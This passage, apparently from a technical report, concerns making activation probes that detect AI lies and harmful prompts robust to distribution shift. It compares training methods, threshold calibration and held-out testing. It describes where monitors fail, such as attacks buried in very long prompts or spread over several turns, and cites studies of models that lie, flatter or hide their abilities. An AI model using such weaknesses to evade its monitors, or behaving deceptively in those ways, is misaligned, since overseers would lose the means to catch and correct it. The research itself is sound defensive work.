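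Mohammad and colleagues combine stability, sensitivity to real changes and the share of traces judged into one score. SIFT scored 0.72 and the best single competitor 0.67. Averaging four copies of that competitor, trained with different random seeds, raised its score to 0.71. When both detectors judged 70% of traces, they scored 0.64 and 0.62, a difference that could easily be chance. An average of four SIFT copies reached 0.76, so SIFT still leads when both methods are averaged, but averaging closes much of the competitor's gap with a single SIFT detector without any invariance training.

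The exact scores are not very trustworthy. The paper gives SIFT a score of 0.72, but its formula gives about 0.40 when applied to SIFT's reported stability, sensitivity and coverage. The headline claim that over 80% of instability comes from random seeds holds for only one of the six detectors. For the other five, seeds account for about 30% or less.

The results for models without public hidden states are also doubtful. SIFT needs activations from every layer, but the reported results include Claude-3 and GPT-4o, which the paper describes as available only through an API. But its list of limitations describes all eight models as white-box models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which can't be right for these two. Their results shouldn't count as evidence that the method works on closed models.

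Mohammad and colleagues suggest that the penalties help mainly by making the network's internal representation vary less between seeds. If so, little of the benefit would carry over to a linear monitor, because a probe trained by regularized logistic regression has a single best solution, which training reaches from any starting point. Adding the IRMv1 penalty makes the outcome depend on where training starts. Arjovsky and colleagues show that the solutions with zero penalty can form several disconnected regions, one of which contains the probe that ignores its input.

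## Pooled data, reweighting and other uses of the same environments

A developer who has built several environments can use the same data to train an ordinary probe without an invariance penalty, by changing which examples are included or how much each one counts. These methods are easier to train than IRM, but most work only if the developer can name the confounding concept.

### Pooling, balancing and worst-group training

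Suppose a developer sorts the training examples into groups, one for each combination of the label and the confounding concept. Let L_g be the average loss in group g, α_g the share of examples in that group, and G the number of groups. Three training methods differ only in how they combine the group losses:

- Pooling (ERM): minimize Σ_g α_g L_g
- Balancing: minimize (1/G) Σ_g L_g
- Worst-group training: minimize the largest L_g

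Pooling needs only the labels. The other two methods also need the concept's value for every training example, but the monitor doesn't need it after deployment.

The first two environments of the earlier worked example contain 2,000 answers between them. The table assumes that A's errors are unrelated to B.

| Group | Answers, pooled | Answers, balanced | Errors using A | Errors using B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
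| Lies, B fires | 850 | 150 | 20% | 0% |
| Lies, B silent | 150 | 150 | 20% | 100% |
| Honest, B fires | 150 | 150 | 20% | 100% |
| Honest, B silent | 850 | 150 | 20% | 0% |
| Error rate, pooled | | | 20% | 15% |
| Error rate, balanced | | | 20% | 50% |

Pooling favours B. In the balanced data, B predicts the label no better than chance, so using it doesn't help a probe. Worst-group training penalises B even more, because B is always wrong in its worst group.

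Balancing by discarding answers leaves only 600 of the 2,000. The developer could keep them all and count each answer in the two small groups 5.7 times as much, which gives about as much information as 1,020 equally weighted answers. However, weights, like the invariance penalties, lose their effect when a probe fits every training example almost perfectly, whereas discarding answers changes the data that the probe has to fit.

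Pooling fails here because of the mix of data in the pool. When the third environment is added in equal numbers, B's error rate rises to 40% and A becomes the better feature, but a logistic probe would still give B a weight about 0.3 times as large as A's. With a threshold strict enough to require both features, the monitor would catch 72% of lies in the first environment and 8% in the third, where it would also flag 18% of honest answers. Balancing the same pool would reduce B's weight to zero.

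Reweighting can't help when a group is empty, for example when every training conversation contains an instruction to be truthful. The developer then has to create the missing examples, as was done with the forced-opposite questions for von Klinski and colleagues' new probe. The number of groups also doubles with each additional yes-or-no concept. Five such concepts and a yes-or-no label make 64 groups, and many of them will probably be tiny.

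### Why worst-group training needs regularization

The usual form of worst-group training comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They wanted a classifier that would do well on any mixture of the known groups. The worst possible mixture consists entirely of the worst group, so minimizing the largest group loss also limits the loss on every other mixture. It doesn't protect against examples outside those groups.

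The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of groups. If a developer used the first two environments as groups, B would get 10% of answers wrong in the first and 20% in the second, while A would get 20% wrong in both. Their worst error rates would be equal, so the method would not favor A. To favor A, it needs groups in which B fails, which a developer can get by splitting the data by label and concept or by including an environment like the third.

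Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds, where only 56 of 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. They also tested it on classifying hair colour, with gender as the spurious cue, and on judging whether one sentence contradicts another, with words like "never" as the spurious cue. The table gives test accuracy for the worst group.

| Training | Birds | Hair colour | Sentence pairs |
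|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, usual settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Worst-group, usual settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| ERM, strong penalty on squared weights | 21.3% | 37.8% | not reported |
| Worst-group, strong penalty on squared weights | 84.6% | 86.7% | not reported |
| ERM, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Worst-group, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With the usual settings, the networks fitted nearly every training image, including those in the rare groups. This almost perfectly satisfied both objectives, and worst-group training helped on only one of the three tasks. Worst-group training needed regularization strong enough to prevent a perfect fit. On the sentence task, only early stopping helped, since a stronger weight penalty gave similar or worse results.

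The ERM rows show that regularization alone made ERM much worse on the rare groups of images, because a classifier that can't fit every example misclassifies the rare ones first. Developers of monitors often use strongly regularized probes, which may have the same problem.

Worst-group training is also vulnerable to bad labels. If annotators mislabelled many answers in one group, that group's loss would stay high for any probe, and training would concentrate on it and fit the other groups less well.

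### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that, contrary to the usual diagnosis, a classifier that relies on a spurious cue has generally learned the right features as well, but its last layer gives them too little weight. In one test, they trained a network on bird photographs in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy on the worst group of ordinary test images was 38.4%. When the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, it reached 94%.

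Their method, deep feature reweighting, follows from this:

1. Train the whole network on all the data with ERM.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small dataset in which all the groups are equally large.

The third step uses held-out data, which worked much better than reusing the training examples. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights lets the regression drop unnecessary features. Kirichenko and colleagues also repeated the regression on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

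| Method | Concept labels needed | Birds | Hair colour | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| ERM on a balanced subset | training and validation data | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | not reported |
| Worst-group training | training and validation data | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Last layer retrained | validation data only | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

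These are again worst-group accuracies. Retraining the last layer roughly matched worst-group training with far fewer concept labels and much less computation. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on the birds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on the comments, because the background and the other cues help on typical examples.

Last-layer retraining is the closest of these methods to fitting a monitor. The language model is already trained and frozen, so only the third step remains, which is to train an ordinary probe on balanced data. For a monitor, last-layer retraining is therefore nearly the same as balancing. The results support the hope that a frozen model contains the features a monitor needs, although the retrained probes of Haller and colleagues show that this isn't always true.

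Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Balancing the data on one concept does not protect against another that nobody recorded, and this is likely to be a problem in realistic data.

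### Do these methods beat IRM?

No published work appears to compare IRM, balancing and worst-group training directly on an activation monitor. The SIFT experiments measured the effect of adding an IRM penalty to one hidden-state detector, but did not test whether balanced data would have worked as well.

No method is clearly best on image benchmarks. In *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), average accuracy across four image domains was 78.6% for ERM, 79.1% for IRM and 77.9% for worst-group training. On DomainNet, one of the DomainBed datasets, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports 40.9%, 33.9% and 33.3% for the same methods in the same order. As in most of DomainBed, the domains in these tests differ mainly in image style, so the results are weak evidence about a feature like B.

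The evidence for IRM is better in text classification. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports that IRM consistently beat ERM on new data when a shortcut was visibly unstable across the training environments. When the label caused the text, this advantage also required the label to be equally common in each environment. On one dataset, IRM made the classifier less sensitive to actors' names but also less accurate. The study did not fully fine-tune language models, so its setting is fairly close to that of a probe.

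IRM's advantage over balancing is that it requires only a record of which environment each example came from, whereas balancing requires someone to name the confounding concept and record it for every example. A developer who can name and record the concept has little reason to accept the difficulties of IRM.

### Training on more styles

Pooling works much better when the developer adds the right variety. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data but did much worse when the style changed. An online summary of the paper reports a mean AUROC across eight styles, including pirate, Shakespearean and sarcastic, of 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest.

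Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. Mean AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger. The larger model's apparent fragility came from narrow training data, and training an ordinary probe on more styles fixed it without an invariance penalty.

The probes may nevertheless have learned to detect an instruction to lie. The system prompts in the data asked for either honest or false answers. According to the same summary, 29 to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been lies, because the models sometimes answered correctly anyway. A probe that detected only whether the answer was true would then have an AUROC of about 0.80 to 0.86. A score of 0.998 suggests that the probe was detecting the prompt, and restyling doesn't remove that cue. Style variants also don't prepare a probe for a different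 type of deception. *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes* (2026), the replication with five small models, notes that Kumar's AUROCs across datasets were as low as 0.147.

### A few examples from the target setting

A developer who knows where the monitor will run can label some data from that setting. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples in four languages, with varied length, tone and format. Probes trained on one language or tone worked about as well on the others, so style matters less for this label than for Kumar's.

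The probes had a mean AUROC of 0.91 on outside datasets such as medical records and conversations about harmful requests. Adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset, half of them high-stakes, raised this to 0.94. With 256 examples, the probes exceeded 0.97 and beat the 70-billion-parameter model prompted to do the same job. Training on the synthetic data first and then on the target examples worked best. Mixing the two from the start was slightly worse, and using the target examples alone was much worse when there were few of them.

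By comparison, von Klinski and colleagues needed 1,486 reviewed questions for their persona environments, and the earlier test of a single feature's stability needed about 1,100 lies per environment. Thirty-two labels take little work to collect if both classes are common. But if only one answer in a thousand is a lie, a developer would have to read about 16,000 random answers to find 16 lies. Reading only the answers that the monitor already flags would be faster, but it would miss the lies that the monitor fails to flag, which are the most useful for training it.

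Each new setting also requires adapting the probe again, and the method doesn't reveal which features the probe uses. A probe adapted to one hospital's records could pick up a new spurious feature there. Part of the gain may come from matching GPT-4o's judgement, since GPT-4o labelled both the training and target data. Before adaptation, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate, so McKenzie and colleagues recommend it as a first filter for a check that uses more compute.

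### Describing activations by reference examples

Another approach changes the probe's inputs. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, replace each activation with its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors. For an activation u and an anchor's activation v, the new coordinate is

arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

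The method joins the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles. With 300 anchors, every example becomes a list of 300 numbers, whatever the size of the model. The main purpose is to reuse a probe on a different model without new labels, though that model must also process the anchors.

The representation can also help when only the data change. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict, partway through a solution, whether a model would solve a problem from the MATH dataset, and tested them on another set of problems, GSM8K. The anchored probe had an AUROC of 75.3 (on a scale of 100) and the standard probe 63.0. When they trained probes on one trivia dataset and tested on another, gains reached 13.1 points. The standard probe used only one layer, so the anchors may not account for all of the improvement.

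Anchored probes did no better than standard ones at safety monitoring, the use closest to this report's concerns, averaging 77.9 against 78.3 across two datasets of harmful requests and toxic chats. Transfer was weaker from curated prompts to real conversations, which lay further from the anchors. A probe for mathematical correctness also failed on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with an AUROC of 52.4, compared with about 78.5 for a probe trained on that model.

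This method does not separate A from B, because distances to the anchors reflect both features. Anchors are better suited to a planned change of model than to a known confounding concept.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mostly on what the developer knows about the coming shift. The rule below is partly an extrapolation from other classifiers, because nobody appears to have compared all these methods on the same monitor.

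| What the developer knows | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| The confounding concept, with examples in every group | Balance the groups and fit an ordinary probe |
| The concept, but some groups are empty | Create the missing examples, then balance |
| The concept, but some groups are small | Reweighting or worst-group training, with strong regularization |
| The kind of change, such as style or language | Generate several variants, pool them, and test on variants left out of training |
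| The setting, with some labelled examples from it | Train on broad data, then continue on the target examples |
| That the language model will change | Anchored probes, checked on the new model |
| Only which environment each example came from | Invariant-subspace methods or an IRM penalty, compared with pooling |
| Nothing about the shift | Pool the most varied data available, and make no claim about untested settings |

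A developer can combine approaches from several rows, for instance by balancing on instructions and adding style variants to every group. The comparison with pooling in the second-to-last row should use an environment left entirely out of training, because a random sample of the pooled data would favour features the environments share.

A narrower monitor may be better when the threat is specific. Natarajan and colleagues concluded from the differences among their ten test datasets that organizations should build specialized probes for particular threats rather than seek a universal deception detector. For example, a company worried that its sales assistant might conceal product defects could build a few environments around concealment, with honest and dishonest answers under each instruction, without covering every other way a model might lie.

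## Deciding which features and monitors to trust

Training on well-chosen data makes a monitor more likely to rely on A than on B, but only further tests can show whether it does. Some of these tests need only data. Others change the model's activations while it runs or check what happens when the conditions of use change.

### Leaving out whole environments

The final test should use environments that supplied no training examples, because a monitor that relies on a spurious feature can easily pass a test on a random sample of the pooled data.

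*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) is a good template for this design. The team got open models to lie in 12 settings and collected about 200,000 labelled examples. The lies included flattering users, hiding abilities and giving false explanations of how the model had reached an answer. The team then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect whether a transcript contained a lie, training on half the lie types and testing on the rest.

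Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training, the only types a random test split would have covered. On other types, AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the same models without fine-tuning. Combining more datasets in training did not close the gap, unlike adding styles in Kumar's experiments.

These detectors are fine-tuned language models, not activation probes, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a probe would transfer. Probe developers can still copy the design.

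The developer has to decide what counts as a separate environment. In this study, a detector trained on denials of ability in an ASCII task transferred well to deliberately bad chess moves, probably because both involve a claimed inability. Holding out the chess data while training on the ASCII task would make the detector look more general than it is. The developer should hold out similar datasets together, including clusters like those Mahadik and Skapars found among sycophancy datasets. Holding out each group in turn and reporting the worst result prevents a good average from hiding a failure on one group.

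An environment also stops being a fair test once the developer has used it to choose a layer, a penalty or a threshold, so tuning requires separate environments. Kramár and colleagues, for example, chose thresholds for ordinary Gemini traffic using prompts unrelated to coding, then tested on coding prompts.

A monitor can fail in a new environment because of problems with the labels. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies in the study by Hopkins and colleagues, about 25% of the labels changed. If 10% of labels in a balanced test set are wrong at random, even a perfect detector has an AUROC of only 0.90. Random errors probably don't explain the drop here, since the detectors reached 0.95 with labels from the same process, but differences in what the labels mean might. A model that plays a company's spokesperson may not represent its false statement as a lie, and Hopkins and colleagues consider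 their role-play labels less certain for this reason.

### False positive rates at a fixed threshold

A monitor may need a new threshold in a new environment even if it still ranks cases well. Suppose scores are normally distributed around 0 for honest answers and around 3 for lies, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer sets the threshold at 2.33. The table shows what happens if a new environment adds 1 to every score or subtracts 1 from it.

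| Environment | AUROC | False positive rate | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Every score 1 higher | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% |
| Every score 1 lower | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |

The upward shift causes nine times as many false alarms, which the people who review alarms would soon notice. The downward shift is more dangerous because the monitor now misses most lies but looks better to anyone who counts only false alarms.

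Averaging over environments hides the problem too. A developer who pools equal amounts of data from the first two rows and wants a 1% false positive rate would set the threshold at about 3.08. The rate would then be 0.1% in one environment and 1.9% in the other.

Real monitors show shifts of this size. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from a curated collection of instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, the false positive rate was 19.8% for a linear probe on Llama-2 and 23.6% for a detector that compares each prompt with stored benign and malicious examples. Setting the threshold on real user prompts controlled the rate better. Gao found a similar problem with AI agents, where thresholds meant to give false alarms in 10% of cases gave them in 18.7 to 20.0%.

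Measuring a low rate takes a fair amount of data. If the true false positive rate is α, the chance that m independent harmless cases all stay below the threshold is

(1 − α)^m

Gao uses this to calculate that certifying a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence takes at least 59 harmless cases. The same formula gives 299 cases for a 1% rate. A monitor whose true rate is exactly 1% would pass all 299 without a false alarm only 5% of the time, so a developer needs a better monitor or a larger sample. Ten attempts at one task don't count as ten independent cases. The result applies only to new cases from the same source, so each environment needs its own sample.

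Adjusting the threshold can't repair a monitor that ranks cases badly. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports activation probes with AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad contrast like the one they were trained on, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on closely matched pairs. Even with new thresholds chosen using labelled examples from the matched pairs, error rates were 0.229 to 0.329. Reporting AUROC alongside the false positive rate shows whether the problem is the threshold or the ranking. If AUROC stays high, a new threshold may be enough, but if it falls, the developer probably needs different features or training data.

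### Calibration in every environment

Developers often convert a monitor's score into a probability. The monitor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. For example, nine in ten of the answers it gives a 90% chance of being a lie should be lies. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proposes checking calibration in each environment separately. In its example, a classifier gives certain patients a 90% chance of illness, but 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The features behind that prediction evidently relate to illness differently in the two hospitals, so some of them may be spurious.

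Wald and colleagues prove that calibration in every environment is nearly the same as invariance. If each score corresponds to the same share of positive cases in every environment, one conversion from scores to probabilities can be right in all of them. Conversely, a classifier that is calibrated in every environment has this property. Checking calibration at each score separately detects the errors that cancelled out in the linear form of IRM.

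It also detects the shifts in the last table. If half the answers are lies, a score of exactly 2.33 means a 92% chance of a lie in the original environment. In an environment where every score is 1 higher, the same score means a 38% chance. No single conversion from scores to probabilities can be right in both, so the monitor needs a separate threshold for each environment or a way to remove the shift.

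Passing the check is weaker evidence when there are few environments. For a linear classifier with normally distributed features, Wald and colleagues prove that calibration rules out every spurious feature if there are more than twice as many environments as spurious features and the environments differ in sufficiently varied ways. These conditions are even stricter than IRM's, and the proof assumes unlimited data.

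The check can also reject a good feature like A if the rate of lying differs between environments, so the developer should first resample the environments to the same rate. But a monitor that always gives that rate as the probability of a lie is then perfectly calibrated and still useless, so the developer has to report calibration together with AUROC or the share of lies caught.

Calibration was still a useful guide in experiments with images. Wald and colleagues trained 300 classifiers on coloured digits, then tested them on digits where the link between colour and label was reversed. Average calibration error in the training environments correlated at −0.92 with accuracy on the reversed digits, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. A developer could likewise use calibration error to choose among candidate monitors, without labels from the shifted environment.

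Recalibrating a finished classifier also helped, raising an ordinary classifier's accuracy in detecting tumours from 66.7% to 71.2% on tissue images from an unseen hospital. This kind of recalibration never reverses the order of two scores, so the gain must have come from a better threshold. Training with a penalty on calibration errors, which can change the features as well, reached 75.8%. Neither result comes from activation monitors, but monitors for malicious prompts have a similar calibration problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers on datasets left out of training and found that a probability threshold of 1%, far below the default of 50%, best balanced missed attacks against false alarms.

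### Intervening on the model

The tests so far only observe the model. They can show that a feature predicts lies in several environments, but not whether the model uses the feature. To find that out, researchers change the feature while the model is running and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Ablation deletes a direction from the activation, as in the staged removal of truth directions, and the model then continues running. Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead. An interchange intervention replaces the feature's value with its value on a different prompt. Any large change to an activation can disrupt a model, so researchers should also test changes of the same size in random directions.

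Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along the truth directions they had extracted in stages. On 1,024 factual questions, they measured the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth increased this difference by 0.05 on average, which raised the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. Steering along the shared direction reduced it by 0.07, which lowered the odds by about 7%.

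Ying and colleagues suggest that shared directions may be good enough for monitoring but not for changing behaviour. The evidence for a general difference is weak. The effects were small, and mostly on the model's confidence rather than on which answer it preferred. All the questions were factual, which favours directions learned from factual statements. The shared direction was partly fitted to sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy made the results even worse.

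*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether features that a model uses are better predictors of its behavior when conditions change. Huang and colleagues predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks, each with two kinds of shift. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds, so it must compare the price with each bound. They used interchange interventions to find where the model represents intermediate results like these.

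Their counterfactual simulation method takes the intermediate result from a new prompt and inserts it into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the outputs change as they should, the model has probably computed the result properly, and the method predicts a correct answer. It was the best method on 8 of the 10 shifts and improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. When the currency in the price task changed from dollars to lira, the AUROC of an ordinary probe on the prompt's last token fell from 0.955 to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation's fell from 0.907 to 0.856.

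Counterfactual simulation runs the model several more times than a probe does, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of features. A fairer comparison uses the same kind of probe on the features the model uses and on the last token. Averaged over the ten shifts, the published AUROCs for these probes are 0.78 and 0.71, respectively. Probes on the features the model uses did better on three of the five tasks and about equally well on the other two.

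### Must the model use the feature?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. A feature the model ignores may predict lies only because the same prompts cause both, and the correlation may not hold on different prompts. An update could also change an unused feature without affecting the model's answers, so ordinary tests of the model would not show that a monitor relying on that feature had stopped working.

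This argument is much stronger for monitors that predict what a model is about to do than for monitors that detect something already in the text. A request for help building a bomb is harmful whether or not the model acts on recognizing it. A feature used to detect such requests therefore needs a stable relation to the text, but it doesn't matter whether the model itself uses the feature.

Intervention tests can also miss features that matter. Munigety (2026, *From Correlation to Cause*) studied sparse autoencoder units in GPT-2 small that fired for particular names. The model still answered 98% of prompts correctly when 15 of these units were ablated at once, apparently because it had other ways to reach the answer. After Munigety reworded the prompts, the units still detected their names perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but ablating one had less than half the effect it had before. This is a small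 study of an old model, but it shows that a feature can remain useful for detection after losing much of its influence on behaviour.

Influence on behaviour doesn't guarantee stability either. A model may well use its representation of an instruction when deciding whether to lie, so ablating feature B could change how often it lies. B would then pass the intervention test, but its relation to lying would still reverse if the instruction were reversed. Huang and colleagues found early-layer representations that strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computed them equally well for right and wrong answers.

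It therefore makes sense to require an intervention test when a monitor predicts future behaviour, and to treat the test as supporting evidence otherwise. A positive result on this test can't make up for failure on a held-out environment. Counterfactual simulation is also hard to apply to lying at present, because it requires a known mechanism for the task.

### Shifts met in service

Conversations with a deployed model are often much longer than the examples used to train its monitor. Kramár and colleagues tested how this difference affects Google's monitors for cyberattacks. They set each probe's threshold on short prompts and used that threshold for every test. The table compares an ordinary linear probe, which averages over tokens, with the design they selected and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same conversations.

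| Test data | Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarms | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless prompts | False alarms | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations | False alarms | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
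| Very long prompts containing an attack | Missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The linear probe misses almost every attack in a long prompt because it averages scores across all tokens, which dilutes the attack's signal. If 500 harmful tokens score 4 and 900,000 other tokens score −1, the average is −0.997, almost the same as the −1 it would be with no attack. This probe also has the lowest false positive rate on long prompts, so it would look like the best choice if that were the only measure.

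The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which an attack can raise however long the prompt is. Taking a maximum can also cause false alarms, because a longer prompt offers more chances for a high score. One design that added up the highest token scores from 20 detectors missed none of the long attacks, but raised false alarms on 82% of long harmless prompts. These failures come from how the probe combines token scores, so they can occur even if its direction is stable. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

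The selected probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, in which the user starts with innocent or ambiguous questions and becomes openly malicious only after several turns. Training included such conversations, so adding an environment to the training data doesn't guarantee good performance on it.

### Repeating the measurements

A monitor's results also depend on chance. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. Compared with a typical seed, this lowered their weighted test error by 0.008 on average, while the choice of design lowered it by up to 0.039. Reporting the typical seed as well as the best one shows how much of the result is due to chance. Regularized logistic regression avoids the seed variation that affected SIFT, so developers using such probes can retrain on resampled data instead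 to see how much the results change.

Even a fixed probe can give different verdicts on the same prompt, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how many prompts they process together and which number format they use. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured this effect on probes for film-review sentiment and spam in three models. Between two such set-ups, 0.076% of verdicts changed when the probes read the end of the prompt, and 2.8% changed by the twentieth generated token.

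The probes' verdicts changed mainly because the text they were reading changed. Small rounding differences sometimes altered the next word the model wrote, and the rest of its answer then diverged. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts at the twentieth token changed, compared with 0.15% where it had stayed the same. Overall accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points, because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. Khatri therefore recommends reporting how often individual verdicts agree and which set-up produced them.

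In Khatri's tests the correct label depended only on the prompt, so when two verdicts conflicted, at least one was wrong. A lie monitor's conflicting verdicts can both be right, because one version of an answer may be a lie and the other honest. Developers should therefore compare verdicts on identical text first, and relabel the answers before comparing verdicts on text that has changed. Monitors with strict thresholds may also be more sensitive to rounding than the simple classifiers in Khatri's tests.

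After a model update, the false positive rate is the first thing to measure again, because Shire and Kim found that it can rise sharply while AUROC hardly changes. Measuring it requires only harmless conversations. Retesting on the held-out environments should come next, since an update can also change how features relate to the label. If the case for a monitor relies on an intervention test, that test needs repeating too. Even if all these results are stable, they don't cover inputs or models that someone has optimized against the monitor.

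### What a reviewer should ask for

Gao proposes that every claim about a monitor specify eight things, including what it predicts, when it reads the activations, what counts as one case and what the alternative is. For a monitor whose developer claims that it relies on a stable feature, the record also has to describe the environments. A reviewer could ask for the following:

| Entry | Example for a lie monitor |
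|---|---|
| Label | The answer contradicts what the model says by default; share of labels changed on review |
| Alarm | One alarm at most per conversation, raised after the answer |
| Set-up | Model version, layer, tokens, number format and threshold |
| Environments | The same questions under instructions to be truthful and to lie |
| Left out of training and tuning | All role-play and all sales conversations |
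| Results for each environment | AUROC, false positive rate and share of lies caught, with the number of independent cases |
| Alternatives | A probe trained on pooled data, and a language model prompted to find lies |
| Interventions | Effect of ablation compared with random directions, or "not tested" |
| Repeatability | Range over resampled training sets, and agreement between runs on identical text |
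| Valid until | The next model update, or use outside the environments listed |
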